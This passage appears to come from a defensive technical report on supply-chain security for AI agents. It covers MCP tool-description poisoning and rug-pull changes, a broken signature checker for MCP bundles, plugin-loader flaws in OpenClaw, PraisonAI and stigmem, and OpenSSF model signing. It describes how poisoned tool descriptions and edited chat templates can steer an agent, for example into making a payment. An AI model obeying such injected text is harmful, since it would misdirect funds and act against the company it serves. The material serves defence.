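Rashidi proposes a defence called "byte-faithful consent". The approval screen must show exactly what the model will receive, with a visible placeholder for each character it can't display, or the client must refuse the description. As in ETDI, the client should also ask for approval again if the approved definition changes. Rashidi notes that signing doesn't replace this defence, because a properly signed tool can still contain hidden text.

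A client could instead remove the invisible characters. It would have to check the signature first, because removing them changes the signed bytes. It should then give the same cleaned text to both the clerk and the model.

### OX Security's survey

OX Security, a company that sells software security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills (written instructions that an agent can load). Infosecurity Magazine reported these figures for MCP servers:

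| Finding | Share | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| OX Security found an owner of the source | 70% | "MCP servers", without saying whether this means all or only flagged ones |
| Runs on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | Not stated |
| Malicious in the first version that OX Security observed | 82% | Not stated, but presumably malicious MCP servers |

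The 82% is very unlikely to refer to all MCP servers, because more than four in five would then be malicious. None of these percentages is a share of the 542,207 components, most of which may be ordinary packages. The article doesn't give the number of MCP servers, and OX Security has a commercial interest in the problem, so these figures are best treated as rough indications.

For comparison, OX Security found an owner for 93% of npm packages. If a server has no identifiable owner, the company has nobody to contact after an incident. If it runs on the publisher's infrastructure, as the supplier's invoice tool does, the company can't check its code either.

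#### Why comparing versions does not help

A client can detect a harmful change only by comparing the description with a harmless earlier version. If the currency converter's description is hostile from the start, the client stores the hash of the hostile text, and every later check passes because the text has not changed.

In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe this limit in a scanner they built for their own servers. The scanner stores a hash of each tool and reports changes, but if a server was already poisoned at the first scan, it would record that server as good. Only the scanner's check for suspicious text could catch such a server on the first day.

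Comparing versions is more useful when the attacker starts with a harmless one. Help Net Security reports that the publisher of the postmark-mcp package released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that sent data out. As with the wallpaper tool, the change was in the code, so comparing only the tool definitions would have missed it.

Pillar Security's *Deadbugz currently active MCP supply chain campaign* describes a server that returned malicious descriptions only after three calls. A scan at the first connection would probably have found nothing, but a client that fetched the definitions again and compared them with the first set could have detected the change.

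The first version OX Security observed may not be the first one published, so some of the servers in the 82% may have had an earlier, harmless version. A company that installs one of these servers today still has the same problem unless it can get a trustworthy copy of that earlier version.

### The argument for signing anyway

Shaikh and Montaruli still recommend signed tool definitions and a list of permitted servers. If the currency converter's description turns out to be hostile, the company can show which key signed it. A registry can revoke that key, and clients can then block every tool that depends on it.

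This works only if the company keeps the tool definitions that were in the model's context at the time, with their signatures. A log of tool calls would not reveal the cause, because the poisoned converter never ran and the log would show only the ledger plugin and its payment.

#### When accountability deters an attacker

The packaging supplier is unlikely to sign a hostile description on purpose. It has contracts and a known address, so it could lose its customers and face a lawsuit in which the signed text would be evidence. An intruder who steals its key has much less to fear, because the evidence points to the supplier.

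The threat of being blocked does little to deter an anonymous developer, who can generate a new key pair for free in less than a second and easily get a new package name. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) describes attackers who register an MCP package under a name that differs from a popular one by a single character.

Even when an author can be identified, the identity may be only an account name. Pillar Security linked the Deadbugz campaign to a GitHub account called zellkernel and a profile on X. Blocking the GitHub account would stop whatever depends on it, but the person behind it could open another.

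The effect of a signature therefore depends on the company's trust policy:

- If the client accepts every valid signature except those from blocked keys, an attacker with a new key gets in immediately.
- If the client accepts only listed signers, a new key is useless until someone adds it to the list. The attacker has to persuade the company to do that, or steal a key that it already accepts.

A registry could make new identities harder to obtain by checking each publisher's legal identity or by imposing a waiting period on new accounts. This would probably deter some attackers, but it would also make publishing harder for honest developers who work alone.

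#### Limiting the damage

An accepted signer can still publish a hostile description, and even the best models follow some of these descriptions. In Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, the vendor Noma Security argues that nobody can guarantee that every MCP server is free of poisoned descriptions. Noma advises companies to limit what an agent can do, how much it can do without a person's approval, and whose permissions it uses.

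Comparing each account number with the one on file would stop the finance agent's payment in this case too. The company could also run the currency converter in a separate agent with no access to the ledger, which would keep the converter's description out of the context of the model that makes payments.

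## MCP bundles and a signature checker that did not work

A local MCP server has no TLS handshake to identify it, so a company has to check the file itself. MCP bundles, a format for distributing these servers, can include a signature. But for months, the official checking tool reported every signed bundle as unsigned.

### What a bundle contains

An MCP bundle is a ZIP archive with the extension `.mcpb` that contains a local MCP server, the libraries it needs and a manifest. Anthropic created the format for Claude Desktop and first called it Desktop Extensions (`.dxt`). The MCP project took it over in November 2025, and Claude Code and MCP for Windows can also install bundles, according to Model Context Protocol (2025).

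Suppose the ledger plugin's publisher also offers it as a bundle. The main part of its `manifest.json` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "ledger",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "author": { "name": "Ledger Tools" },
  "server": {
    "type": "node",
    "entry_point": "server/index.js",
    "mcp_config": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["${__dirname}/server/index.js"]
    }
  }
}
```

The `command` and `args` fields determine which program the application starts, so anyone who can change the manifest can choose what runs.

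Anthropic's *Build a desktop extension with MCPB* describes three ways to install a bundle in Claude Desktop: double-clicking it, dragging it into the window or selecting it in the settings. Each opens a screen where the user reviews the extension's details and permissions before installing it. The name and author come from the manifest, where an attacker can enter any publisher's name.

### How the signing command works

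Developers build bundles with the command-line tool `mcpb`. The `mcpb sign` command hashes the archive, puts the hash in a list of attributes and signs the list with the publisher's private key. It stores the signature, attributes and certificate in PKCS#7, a standard container for signatures, and appends that container to the archive.

StackQL, a software project that distributes its own MCP server as a bundle, documents the layout:

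| Part of the file | Size |
|---|---|
| ZIP archive | Varies |
| `MCPB_SIG_V1`, which marks the start | 11 bytes |
| Length of the PKCS#7 data | 4 bytes |
| PKCS#7 data | Varies |
| `MCPB_SIG_END`, which marks the end | 12 bytes |

An attacker can remove a bundle's signature, as with an agent card, so the signature protects only users whose application refuses unsigned bundles or who know that the publisher always signs.

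StackQL doesn't normally sign its bundles, because `mcpb sign` needs the private key in a file and StackQL's key is on a YubiKey, a hardware device that never releases it. On Windows and macOS, StackQL instead relies on a signature on the program inside the bundle, which the operating system can check. That signature doesn't cover the manifest, so an intruder could leave the signed program unchanged, add a second program and edit the manifest to start the second one.

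### Why every signed bundle was "unsigned"

The `mcpb verify` command used node-forge, a JavaScript cryptography library. Nobody had implemented the library's function for verifying PKCS#7 signatures, so it always stopped with an error. The tool caught the error and returned the status "unsigned". The resulting message was "ERROR: Extension is not signed", as shown in *fix*, a correction that bryan-anthropic proposed in March 2026.

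| Bundle | What the tool should report | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Without a signature | Unsigned | Unsigned |
| With a valid signature | Valid signature | Unsigned |
| Changed after signing | Invalid signature | Unsigned |

The tool never reported a hostile bundle as properly signed, so in that respect it failed closed. But it also rejected bundles that publishers had just signed, so it couldn't distinguish genuine bundles from altered ones, and publishers had good reason to ignore it. StackQL's build script treats the result as advisory and checks only that the bundle contains a signature block. That check is reasonable immediately after signing, but users shouldn't rely on it, because anyone can append a block.

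An automated test should have found the fault. It signed a bundle with a self-signed certificate, which the publisher issues to itself, and checked the tool's result. But the test accepted both "self-signed" and "unsigned", so it passed. The tool's code also looked for the certificate's authority on the operating system's list first and returned "unsigned" if the authority wasn't there, so it could never have returned "self-signed", even with a working library function.

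#### The proposed fixes

The first report of the fault is issue 21 in the project's GitHub repository. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) in one series, so the report is older than all four fixes below:

| Pull request | Proposal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 195, by vcolin7 | Replaces the missing library function | Still in conflict with newer code when bryan-anthropic closed 212 |
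| 212, by bryan-anthropic, March 2026 | Updates 195 for the newer code | Closed in favour of 195 |
| 220, by bryan-anthropic, 25 March 2026 | Corrects a length field in bundles signed with other tools | Replaced by 222 |
| 222 | Reserves space for the signature before signing | Proposed as the new method for other signing tools |

The replacement function in bryan-anthropic's version hashes the archive, compares the result with the hash in the signed attributes, and then checks the signature on those attributes. As with HTTP message signatures, both checks are necessary because the signature covers only the recorded hash.

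On 2 June 2026, the developer andy-liner published another fix in a separate copy of the project and noted that 195 still lacked a change the current code needed. Snyk's *@anthropic-ai/mcpb vulnerabilities* dates the released version, 2.1.2, to 4 December 2025, and depscope's *@anthropic-ai/mcpb* still listed it as current in June, with about 36,900 downloads a week. Neither site listed any known vulnerabilities in it, so a company that relied on such a site would not have learned that the signature check didn't work.

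#### What a working check would show

With 212, the tool printed "Signature is valid (self-signed)" and "Signed by: Test Publisher" for a test bundle. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate in any name, so the company would still have to compare the certificate's fingerprint with one received from the publisher by another route.

In andy-liner's version, a valid signature from a certificate authority that the operating system doesn't trust still produces "unsigned". A company with a private authority would have to add that authority to each machine's trusted list. Otherwise, its signed bundles would be labelled "unsigned", just like bundles with no signature.

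### A length field that changed after signing

A ZIP archive ends with a record that includes the length of an optional comment. The appended signature counts as this comment. Claude Desktop's ZIP reader checks the length strictly, and it rejected one signed bundle because the length field held 0 instead of the expected 2,774 bytes.

An earlier change, pull request 204, made `mcpb sign` write the correct length. But the command did so after computing the signature, and the field is part of the signed archive:

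| | When the tool signs | In the finished bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Comment length | 0 | 2,774 |
| The two bytes of the field, in hexadecimal | `00 00` | `D6 0A` |
| SHA-256 hash | Matches the signed attributes | Does not match |

A strict verifier would therefore reject every bundle signed with the project's own command. The first fault probably hid this one, because `mcpb verify` never reached the hash comparison.

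The verifier can allow for the change by setting the field back to 0 before hashing, as pull request 212 does. Pull request 222 instead reserves the space and sets the length before signing, so the signature covers the archive as users receive it. This is the better solution, because every application has to implement each exception in a verifier the same way.

In pull request 220, bryan-anthropic compares the format with three other signed formats that use ZIP:

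| Format | Position of the signature | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Android packages (APK, signature scheme 2 and later) | In a block before the archive's index | The index moves, and Android's verification rules allow for this |
| Chrome extensions (CRX3) | In a header before the archive | The archive stays the same |
| VS Code extensions (VSIX) | In a separate file | The archive stays the same, but the signature can get lost |
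| MCP bundles | After the end of the archive | The length field has to change |

### What Claude Desktop checks

The faults above were in the command-line tool, and Claude Desktop may behave differently. An early description of the format, Anthropic's *Desktop Extensions (DXT)*, states that the application uses the project's code to "load and verify" extensions, but "verify" could refer to checking the manifest rather than the signature. Anthropic's *Desktop extensions* lists "Sign and verify extensions" as a feature of the format and its tools, but does not state that the application verifies extensions at installation or at each start.

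StackQL reports that Claude Desktop labels its bundles "unsigned", which is correct. The label doesn't show how the application would treat a bundle with an invalid signature.

A test in pull request 220 was also inconclusive. Claude Desktop installed a signed bundle from the software company Autodesk after bryan-anthropic had corrected the bundle's length field, which changed two signed bytes. The application may not have checked the signature, may have allowed for the changed bytes, or may have treated the bundle as unsigned and installed it anyway.

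#### Requiring signatures

Administrators can require signed extensions in at least one version of Claude Desktop, the one that companies run with a model from their own provider, such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Configuration changelog* lists the setting as `isDesktopExtensionSignatureRequired`. The entry doesn't specify which signers the application accepts or when it checks signatures.

Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* lists no such policy setting for the standard version. An administrator shouldn't assume that the key works there, because the two versions don't share all their settings. Anthropic's *Configuration reference* notes that the version for other providers ignores keys intended only for the standard one.

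Before relying on the setting, the company should try to install four bundles:

- one without a signature
- one that someone changed after signing
- one signed with an unfamiliar self-signed certificate
- one with a genuine signature from an accepted publisher.

The application should install only the last. The company should also change a file in an installed extension and restart the application to see whether the application checks again at load time.

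Administrators can also switch extensions off completely. Extensions are on by default in the standard version, but since 7 July 2026 they have been off by default in the version for other providers. To block all local servers on the Enterprise plan, an administrator must turn off "Allow local MCP servers" and also choose "Block all desktop extensions", because extensions can still run local servers when only the first setting is changed.

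#### The allowlist

Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can use an allowlist to limit which extensions users can install. The allowlist is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist* (2026). When an owner turns it on, Claude Desktop deletes the extensions that users have already installed. Users can then install only listed extensions from the built-in directory, and can no longer install a bundle by dragging or clicking it. Owners can upload the company's own bundles and add them to the list.

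### Example – a bundle in an email

A thief emails the accounts clerk a bundle called "Ledger update". If the allowlist is on, the clerk can't install it by double-clicking, whatever signature it has. If the company only requires a signature, the bundle would pass the check as long as Claude Desktop accepts the thief's certificate.

The allowlist controls which extensions users can install, and it works without signatures. But it doesn't show that the installed code is the code somebody reviewed. Anthropic reviews submissions to its directory for quality and security, and installed extensions update automatically. According to StackQL's release instructions, directory submissions are one-off, and routine new versions don't require resubmission. If so, the clerk may receive newer code than Anthropic reviewed.

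Anthropic also warns that the allowlist doesn't protect against changes to a server's files after installation. To detect such changes at each start, the application would need the original archive or a protected record of the hashes of the unpacked files.

### Hashes in the MCP registry

The MCP registry requires a SHA-256 hash for every bundle. StackQL publishes four bundles per release for different operating systems and processors. It stores each bundle on GitHub with a hash file and copies the hashes into its registry entry.

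The hash covers the whole bundle, including any signature, so publishers have to sign first and compute the hash afterwards. StackQL's signing script does this automatically.

Rebuilding a bundle also changes its hash, even if the version number stays the same. The old registry entry is immutable, so it no longer matches the file. StackQL's instructions are to publish a new entry, such as 0.10.500.1 in place of 0.10.500, and mark the old one as deleted. Until then, clients that check the hash will reject the rebuilt bundle, just as they would reject a malicious replacement.

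In StackQL's manual release process, one computer builds the Mac bundle and uploads it to GitHub with its hash. A second computer downloads that hash and puts it in the registry entry. If an intruder replaces the bundle and its hash file before the second computer downloads the hash, the registry entry will contain the hash of the hostile bundle. Sending the hash directly from the first computer to the second would prevent this.

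Once the registry entry contains the right hash, it protects against some attackers:

| Attacker | Does the registry hash stop them? |
|---|---|
| Changes the bundle on its way from GitHub | Yes |
| Replaces the bundle on GitHub | Yes |
| Controls the registry | No, they can direct clients to another bundle and give its hash |
| Controls the publisher's registry account | No, if the client accepts new versions |
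| Publishes a hostile bundle under their own name | No |
| Changes the server's files after installation | No |

The hash also doesn't protect the clerk who receives a bundle by email, unless the application finds the matching registry entry and compares its hash with the bundle's. A client that already trusts the publisher's key or certificate authority could check the emailed bundle's signature instead.

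## Plugin loaders that ran code without checking it

A bundle's signature or hash protects the accounts company only if a program checks it before the code runs. Security advisories from 2026 describe four flaws that let plugin loaders in OpenClaw, PraisonAI and stigmem run code without this check. The official checker for MCP bundles had the opposite problem and rejected genuine files.

### Download, installation and load

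A program can check a plugin at download, at installation and each time it loads the plugin, but no check can detect changes made after it runs.

| Moment | What the program can check | What can still happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Whether the archive matches the expected hash or signature | Someone changes the archive before installation |
| Installation | Whether the unpacked files are complete and the user accepts the plugin's permissions | Someone changes the installed files |
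| Load | Whether the bytes about to run are the ones the company approved | The plugin does what its author wrote, good or bad |

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. According to its current installation guide, it prepares new plugin files from npm in a private staging folder and replaces the installed version only after it has run integrity checks, applied the company's install policy and obtained the user's consent. If the policy produces a warning and the user continues, OpenClaw evaluates the staged files again, which should catch any change made while the user was reading. The guide covers only installation and doesn't describe a hash check when the plugin loads.

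### Example – valid on Monday, altered on Tuesday

Suppose the ledger plugin is a single file, `ledger.py`.

| Time | Event | Hash of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The installer verifies the publisher's signature and copies the file to the plugin folder | `3fa1...` |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | Malware running under the clerk's account changes the file, so that payments go to a thief | `c07e...` |
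| Wednesday, 8:00 | The clerk starts the application, which reads the file and runs it | `c07e...` |

The publisher's signature is still genuine on Wednesday, but it belongs to Monday's file, and the application never checks it against the new one. If the application hashed the file at every start, it would detect the mismatch and refuse to run the plugin. Hashing a 5 MB plugin takes about a hundredth of a second on an ordinary laptop. Model files can be thousands of times larger, so checking them takes longer.

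The code that a running application has already loaded stays in memory. But a plugin can load more files while it runs, and each of them needs its own check. OpenClaw keeps the old files after an upgrade because running plugins may still need them.

### Archives without a hash check

OpenClaw users can get plugins from ClawHub, the project's registry. Until April 2026, OpenClaw could install a plugin archive from ClawHub without enforcing the hashes for the archive or its files, according to OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), which reproduces OpenClaw's own advisory. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-42428.

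The missing check helps an attacker who can replace the archive but can't change the information ClawHub publishes about it. vuln.today's *OpenClaw CVE-2026-42428* (2026) gives two examples, someone who intercepts the download and someone who controls the package that the server sends. TLS should normally stop the interception, so the missing check matters most when someone replaces the archive on the server.

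According to OpenClaw's release notes, *npm openclaw 2026.4.7*, the fix makes the program compare the archive's SHA-256 hash with the one in ClawHub's version metadata and refuse the plugin if that hash is missing or malformed.

The advisory lists 2026.4.8 as the patched version, but the notes for 2026.4.7 already include the fix. vuln.today also notes that the code change linked as the patch concerns network requests, not plugin archives. The advisory calls the linked version a "verified fixed tree", so the link probably points to a version of the code that contains the fix, rather than to the fix itself. The safer choice is to install 2026.4.8 or later.

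A hash from ClawHub doesn't stop an intruder who controls ClawHub. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* lists a further defence, signed marketplace feeds (catalogues of available plugins). Users can configure which keys they trust for these feeds, and OpenClaw keeps its protection against old feeds when a key changes. An intruder would then need the feed's signing key to change the catalogue unnoticed.

### Any Python file in a folder

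*CVE-2026-61446 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a plugin manager in PraisonAI, which runs teams of AI agents. The manager ran Python files from two folders, one in the current project and one in the user's home folder. It did not check signatures or hashes, or restrict what the files could do. Copying a file into either folder installed it, and the code ran when the plugin system started.

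An attacker therefore only needed to write one file to the right place. NVD's examples of how to do this are a compromised dependency, a supply-chain attack and path traversal (a flaw that lets an attacker choose where a program saves a file).

Someone who can write to the clerk's home folder can often run code anyway, for example by changing a startup script, so the flaw is less serious when attackers already control the clerk's account. It matters more when an attacker can write a file but has no way to run it, because the plugin manager will run it. The project folder is also a risk, since projects often come from other people. If the clerk downloads a sample project that includes a plugin folder and starts PraisonAI there, the plugin would presumably run.

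Version 1.6.78 fixes the flaw, but neither NVD nor VulnCheck's *PraisonAI before 1.6.78 Remote Code Execution via Plugin Auto-Discovery* explains how. The new version may check signatures, or it may only require the user to turn plugins on. A company could put a harmless unsigned plugin in each folder and see whether PraisonAI runs it. For those who can't upgrade yet, OffSeq suggests letting only trusted users write to the folders.

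The version number belongs to the package `praisonaiagents`. The main PraisonAI package has higher version numbers, such as 4.6.40, so a company that checks only that package could wrongly conclude that it has the fix.

#### Checks that cover only some routes

PraisonAI also loaded Python files in other places. In version 4.6.32, the developers added a setting that must allow local tools before PraisonAI runs them. According to Rapid7, the developers missed two places in another file, which ran code without checking the setting until version 4.6.40. Rapid7 also describes a workflow feature that ignored such settings and ran a file named `tools.py` from the workflow's folder. The developers fixed this in 1.6.78 as well.

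If each part of a program loads files in its own way, developers have to add every new check in several places and can miss one. Loading all files through one function makes this less likely.

### One setting that turned signatures off

The package `stigmem-node` runs a stigmem node, which can load plugins and exchange data with other nodes. Unlike the other loaders, it had a signature check, but a flaw (CVE-2026-76241) let an operator switch off enforcement with a single setting.

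Suppose a developer turns enforcement off to test an unfinished plugin, and a colleague later copies the settings to a shared server. If less trusted users can write to the plugin folder on that server, they can add an unsigned plugin that runs with the node's permissions. OSV's *CVE-2026-76241* (2026) describes both conditions, the disabled enforcement and the writable folder. An outsider who can't write to the folder can't use this attack.

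In version 0.9.0a2, an operator must also set a second value to confirm the choice, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47582 · Pypi · Stigmem-Node* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory. This should prevent some accidents. But an operator who sets both values still gets no protection, and copying a file that contains both will copy the confirmation too. A setting that expired after a day, or worked only on a named test machine, would be harder to carry over by mistake.

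The project published its advisory on 29 May 2026, according to GitLab's *GHSA-w7pm-9g55-mxfm* (2026), but the CVE record did not appear until 19 August. A company that watched only CVE records would have learned of the flaw 82 days late. Both the affected and the fixed versions are early test releases, which probably limited how many shared servers were at risk.

On the same day in May, the project published a similar advisory about mutual TLS. GitLab's *GHSA-jmfc-hfjq-pxcp* (2026) describes nodes that accepted connections from other machines while their operators had mutual TLS switched off, so their traffic could cross the network unencrypted.

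### The wrong plugin under the right name

OpenClaw includes plugins for messaging services such as Slack and Telegram, which it calls channels. It can also find plugins in a workspace, the folder an agent works in. If a workspace plugin has the same name as a bundled one, OpenClaw has to determine which one the user means.

Before version 2026.4.10, OpenClaw's lookup during channel setup could choose the workspace plugin and load it without the intended trust check, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-82QX-6VJ7-P8M2* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's advisory for CVE-2026-43571. In the fixed version, setup looks in trusted catalogues and excludes the workspace where it shouldn't be used.

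An attacker can put a plugin in the user's workspace, for example by publishing a project that the user downloads. OpenClaw loads this plugin instead of the bundled one, so the attack works even if the bundled plugin is genuine and unaltered.

OpenClaw had fixed a similar flaw in version 2026.4.2. That flaw let a workspace plugin run during setup even while it was disabled, according to GCVE's *GHSA-2QRV-RC5X-2G2H* (2026). The earlier fix made one part of setup ignore untrusted workspace plugins, but catalogue lookups could still return them.

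The severity ratings do not help much in comparing the two flaws. Both let a workspace plugin run during setup, but the earlier one is rated "moderate" and the later one "high", with a score of 8.8 out of 10 on one scale in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43571* (2026).

Under OpenClaw's current rule, workspace plugins don't run until the user enables them, even during channel setup. Name collisions still affected an inspection command, which could load the wrong plugin when two had the same name, until the August release fixed it.

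### Has anyone exploited these flaws?

None of the four records reports an attack, but they differ in how much they reveal:

| Flaw | Evidence about exploitation |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, missing hash check | vuln.today lists the US cybersecurity agency CISA's assessment as "none" |
| PraisonAI, plugin folders | NVD and VulnCheck don't mention any attacks |
| stigmem, signature setting | OffSeq had no evidence of exploitation in November 2026 |
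| OpenClaw, name collision | The advisory doesn't mention any attacks |

This is weak evidence that nobody used them. Researchers may never notice an altered plugin on one person's computer, and a loader that doesn't check plugins won't log a failed check. OffSeq itself warns against taking a lack of evidence as a sign of safety.

### A correct loading procedure

A loader for the finance agent could work as follows:

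```
load_plugin(name):
    entry  = trusted_catalogue.find(name)
    code   = read_file(entry.path)       # the only read
    digest = sha256(code)

    record = entry.signed_record         # name, version, digest
    signer = verify_signature(record, policy.keys)

    if signer is none:            refuse
    if record.name != name:       refuse
    if record.digest != digest:   refuse
    if not policy.allows(signer, name, record.version):
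                                  refuse

    run(code)                            # the same bytes
```

An error at any point, such as a missing record, must also lead to a refusal.

The loader starts with a trusted catalogue, so a plugin in a downloaded project can't take the place of the ledger plugin. It then reads the plugin file into memory and hashes it. The publisher's signature covers a small record with the plugin's name, version and hash. The loader detects Tuesday's change by comparing the two hashes, which connects the signature to the bytes in memory.

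The policy has to specify which plugins each signer may supply, so that the currency converter's developer can't supply a plugin called "ledger". It can also set a minimum version to prevent rollbacks.

Most plugins have more than one file, so the record needs a hash for each, and the loader has to apply the same check to every file the plugin imports. Corgea's *OpenClaw's marketplace runtime extension metadata could point at unscanned payloads* describes a related problem in OpenClaw before version 2026.5.18, where a marketplace plugin's metadata could make OpenClaw load code outside the parts of the package that it had reviewed.

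#### Why the loader should read the file only once

Suppose the loader checks `ledger.py` and then gives the file's path to another function, which opens the file again and runs it. An attacker can change the file between the two reads:

| Time | Loader | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Reads the file and finds the right hash | |
| 10 ms | Verifies the signature | Replaces the file |
| 12 ms | Reads the file again and runs it | |

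Every check passes, but the loader runs a file it never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The attacker has to swap the file in the short interval between the check and the load, but may be able to try often. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The mistake is easy to make in Python. PraisonAI's plugin manager used standard import functions that read a file from its path. If a developer added a hash check before these functions, the program would read the file twice, once to check it and once to run it. Python may also run a saved compiled copy, which a check of the source file doesn't cover. A loader can avoid both problems by compiling and running the bytes it read for the hash check.

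Cisco AI Defense offers a separate scanner that inspects each plugin folder shortly before OpenClaw loads it and can verify signatures against a list of trusted keys. But the same difficulty remains if OpenClaw then reads the files itself, because someone could change them after the scan.

Another defence is to keep plugins in a folder that the clerk's account can't change. Malware running under that account then can't replace a plugin, even between two reads. The installer needs a separate account with permission to write there.

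#### Attackers who can change the loader

The loader's code, trusted keys and policy are usually files on the same disk as the plugin. The check works only if the attacker can't change these too:

| What the attacker can change | Result |
|---|---|
| The plugin | The loader refuses it, because the hash is wrong |
| The plugin and its signed record | The loader refuses it, because the attacker can't sign the new record with an accepted key |
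| The plugin, its record and the trusted keys | The plugin runs, because the attacker can add their own key and sign with it |
| The plugin and the loader | The plugin runs, because the attacker can remove the check |
| The plugin and a setting that disables the check | The plugin runs |

The last three attackers defeat the check without breaking any cryptography. The loader checks the plugin against whatever keys and rules it finds, so it can't detect that someone has replaced them. A second program could check the loader, but the attacker might be able to change that program too.

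An administrator's account should therefore own the application, the keys and the policy, and the clerk's account should only be able to read them. The operating system can also verify the application's own signature before starting it. This doesn't help against an attacker with administrator rights, who can change the operating system's settings.

A plugin that has already run can also interfere with later checks. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) states that OpenClaw plugins run inside OpenClaw's own process and that the project treats them as trusted code. A hostile plugin could therefore change the loader in memory, even if it can't write to the loader's file. The loader has to check each plugin before running any of that plugin's code, including setup code.

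### The cost of failing closed

A loader that fails closed also rejects genuine files when something goes wrong with the check. Coder, which provides remote development environments, had this problem with its extension for the VS Code editor.

The extension downloads a command-line program that connects developers to their remote workspaces. Since version 1.10.0, it has checked the program's signature with a public key included in the extension. When the key expired, the check began to fail for everyone with an affected version (Coder, 2026). Users who needed to download or update the program couldn't connect to their workspaces.

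Coder extended the key's expiry date, which added a new signature to the key. Standard GPG tools accept a key renewed this way, but OpenPGP.js, the library in Coder's extension, treated it as a "reformatted key" and rejected it. Version 1.12.1, released on 23 January 2026, contained the renewed key and a fix for the library's behaviour.

For users who couldn't update right away, Coder suggested turning on `coder.disableSignatureVerification`. This got people back to work, but the extension would then also accept a program that an attacker had altered. Coder tells users to turn verification back on after the update. Someone who forgets will probably not notice, because everything still works. The result is much like that of a test setting copied to a stigmem server.

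GitHub (2024) had a similar problem with the key for the Linux packages of its command-line program. The key expired on Friday, 6 September 2024, and users had to install a new one to continue verifying releases. GitHub announced this the following week.

A damaged signature can also block a genuine file. The user Steve_Han reported in *Ms-toolsai.jupyter extension fails to install via CLI/UI* that the editor Cursor wouldn't install an extension because its signature file contained 64 bytes of text instead of an archive. The extension itself was a valid 12 MB ZIP file. Cursor removed everything it had just installed, including other extensions with no fault, and showed only the message "[object Object]". The installer was right to refuse, since a valid ZIP file can still be malicious, but the message didn't explain the problem.

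#### Failing open

A program that fails open would have kept Coder's users connected. But it would also accept a hostile plugin whenever an attacker could make the check fail, for example by deleting the signature or blocking the server that supplies the keys. The loader usually can't distinguish a signature missing because of an attack from one missing by mistake.

Some programs leave the decision to the user. In the forum thread *Vscode oss can't verify extensions*, users of an open-source version of VS Code describe a message with the option "Install Anyway (Don't Verify Signature)". This option is safer than a permanent setting if it applies only to that extension. But the person who clicks it usually wants to continue working and has no way to find out why the check failed.

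#### Narrower exceptions

If the ledger plugin's key expires on a Friday when the company has to pay its suppliers, the clerk shouldn't decide whether to turn verification off. An administrator could phone the publisher, ask for the SHA-256 hash of the current version and make an exception for only that file until Monday. Payments could continue, and the loader would still refuse any other unsigned or altered plugin.

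Publishers can prevent most of these failures by distributing a renewed key well before the old one expires and testing it with the software their users have. In Coder's case, a key that standard tools accepted still failed in the company's own extension.

A verifier could also accept files that the publisher signed before the key expired, but it would need a date from an independent timestamping service. The date in an ordinary signature comes from the signer's computer, so a thief with an expired key could backdate a signature.

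## Signed model files and the OpenSSF Model Signing specification

The finance agent's language model is an artifact too, and the company needs to know whether the files on its disk are the ones the publisher released. Models differ from plugins mainly in size. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and publishers often split it into about 30 files.

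The model's folder also contains smaller files. A configuration file describes the model's structure, a tokenizer file specifies how to cut text into the pieces the model processes, and a chat template arranges instructions, messages and tool definitions into a single text. Anyone who can edit the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined attacks that used templates and similar files in releases where only some files, such as the weights, were signed. The signatures did not cover the templates, so they did not stop the attacks. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented them.

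### One signature for a whole folder

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, published a format for signing model files in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as suitable for model files of any type and size. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. This avoids the problem seen in MCP bundles, whose length field changed after signing.

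A publisher's signing program builds the signature in layers:

1. It hashes every file in the folder.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement, which also specifies what kind of claim the publisher is making. The statement follows in-toto, a standard format for claims about software.
4. It signs the statement and puts both into an envelope, so that the manifest and its signature can't get separated.
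5. It adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one file, called a bundle.

For a small model with three files, the manifest inside the statement might look like this (simplified, with shortened hashes):

```json
[
  { "path": "config.json",       "sha256": "41ac..." },
  { "path": "model.safetensors", "sha256": "8be0..." },
  { "path": "tokenizer.json",    "sha256": "d927..." }
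]
```

The envelope contains the exact bytes the publisher signed, so the verifier doesn't have to rebuild them in a fixed form, as an A2A client must with an agent card.

Sigstore, an open-source project that provides signing tools, maintains the reference program for OMS. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program verifies a model by checking the signature on the statement, then hashing the model's files again and comparing the results with the signed list.

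### Example – three changes to a signed model

Suppose the company downloads this model, and someone with access to its machine then alters the weights, deletes the tokenizer file and adds a Python file.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the disk | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `41ac...` | `41ac...` | Same |
| `model.safetensors` | `8be0...` | `5f13...` | Different |
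| `tokenizer.json` | `d927...` | | Missing |
| `helper.py` | | `77c2...` | Not in the manifest |

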